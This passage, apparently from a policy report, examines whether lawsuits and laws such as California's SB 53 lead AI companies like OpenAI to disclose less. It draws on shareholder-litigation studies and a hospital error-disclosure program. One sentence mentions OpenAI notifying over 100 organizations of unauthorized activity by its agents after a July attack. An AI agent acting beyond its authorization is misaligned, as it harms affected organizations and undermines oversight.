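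Encode objected in writing, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Under federal rules, someone who objects this way can withhold the documents unless a judge orders otherwise, so this demand seems to have ended without a ruling. Calvin also said the magistrate judge had criticized OpenAI's behavior in discovery more broadly, but that criticism wasn't a ruling that the subpoenas were improper.

The subpoenas didn't silence these two groups. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 a few months later, and Calvin helped write the September report on the restructuring. Smaller organizations may still have decided that criticizing OpenAI wasn't worth the legal fees.

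### Whether legal exposure makes companies say less

Some people worry that lawsuits reward companies for staying silent and making vague promises, while others think laws like SB 53 can remove that reward. They disagree mainly about whether a company that stays silent is legally safer than one that speaks.

For AI companies, the evidence so far consists of a few suggestive cases. The best one involves the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European code of practice. Not For Private Gain argues that it is a "watered-down version" of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. It leaves out the promise to stop development at the critical level, mostly covers models released outside the company, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI can be fined under SB 53 for breaking the new framework. If the older, stricter framework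 doesn't carry the same penalties, OpenAI faces weaker penalties for breaking its firmest promises.

That fits the theory that legal exposure weakens promises but doesn't prove it. Companies commonly write compliance documents to match what a law requires and keep more ambitious policies elsewhere. OpenAI also left the stricter framework in place and apparently followed it in August.

Other examples are weaker. Transparency scores fell in 2025, before the state suits against OpenAI, so those suits can't explain the fall. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* notes that OpenAI cut the word from the mission statement in a tax filing while facing suits over safety. But the company was also restructuring at the time, and nothing in the filing shows that lawyers asked for the cut.

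Some of OpenAI's conduct counts against the worry that lawsuits make companies disclose less. After the July attack, it told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). *OpenAI Report Card* says the company also urged California's governor to strengthen SB 53, including with independent audits. But most of this came before California sued. If OpenAI's reports become shorter and vaguer in 2027, the worry will look better founded.

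Researchers have studied the question for much longer in financial markets, where shareholders sue companies over misleading statements. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) compared what companies told investors before and after such suits. It found no sign that the companies became more open, and consistent signs that they disclosed less. This supports the lawyers' instinct that a company will say less after being sued.

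Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) reached a different result in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*. They studied three legal changes that made shareholder suits easier or harder for some companies, and compared those companies with others. Companies published more earnings forecasts, especially ones containing bad news, when the risk of a suit rose, and fewer when it fell. Both findings can be right. Shareholders often sue because a company hid bad news, so the threat of a suit is a reason to release it early, but a company that has already been sued may decide that its forecasts led to the suit.

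AI companies are in a similar position only where hiding a problem is legally risky. SB 53 creates that risk for the critical safety incidents it requires companies to report. Companies have a stronger incentive to keep quiet about an embarrassing test result that no law requires them to publish and no customer has asked about, because SB 53 creates much less risk in that case.

Hospitals offer evidence on what happens when an organization admits its mistakes. In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared its records from before and after the change, covering 1995 to 2007. Many hospital lawyers had feared that disclosure would lead to many more lawsuits,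 but monthly lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters, and new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during part of that period, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the program.

The Michigan hospitals told injured patients privately and offered them money. OpenAI's notices to affected organizations resemble this more than its public reports do, because public reports also reach attorneys general and people with no claim to settle. A developer that copied the program would have to promptly pay people harmed by its agents, and the study is not evidence that publishing an apology alone would reduce lawsuits.

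It is also uncertain how much liability improves safety. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no significant link between a greater risk of being sued and better care. But insurance usually pays the damages doctors owe, and their premiums often depend little on their own record. A developer that had to pay for its own failures, or rebuild its test environments under a court order, would have more reason to change than doctors do.
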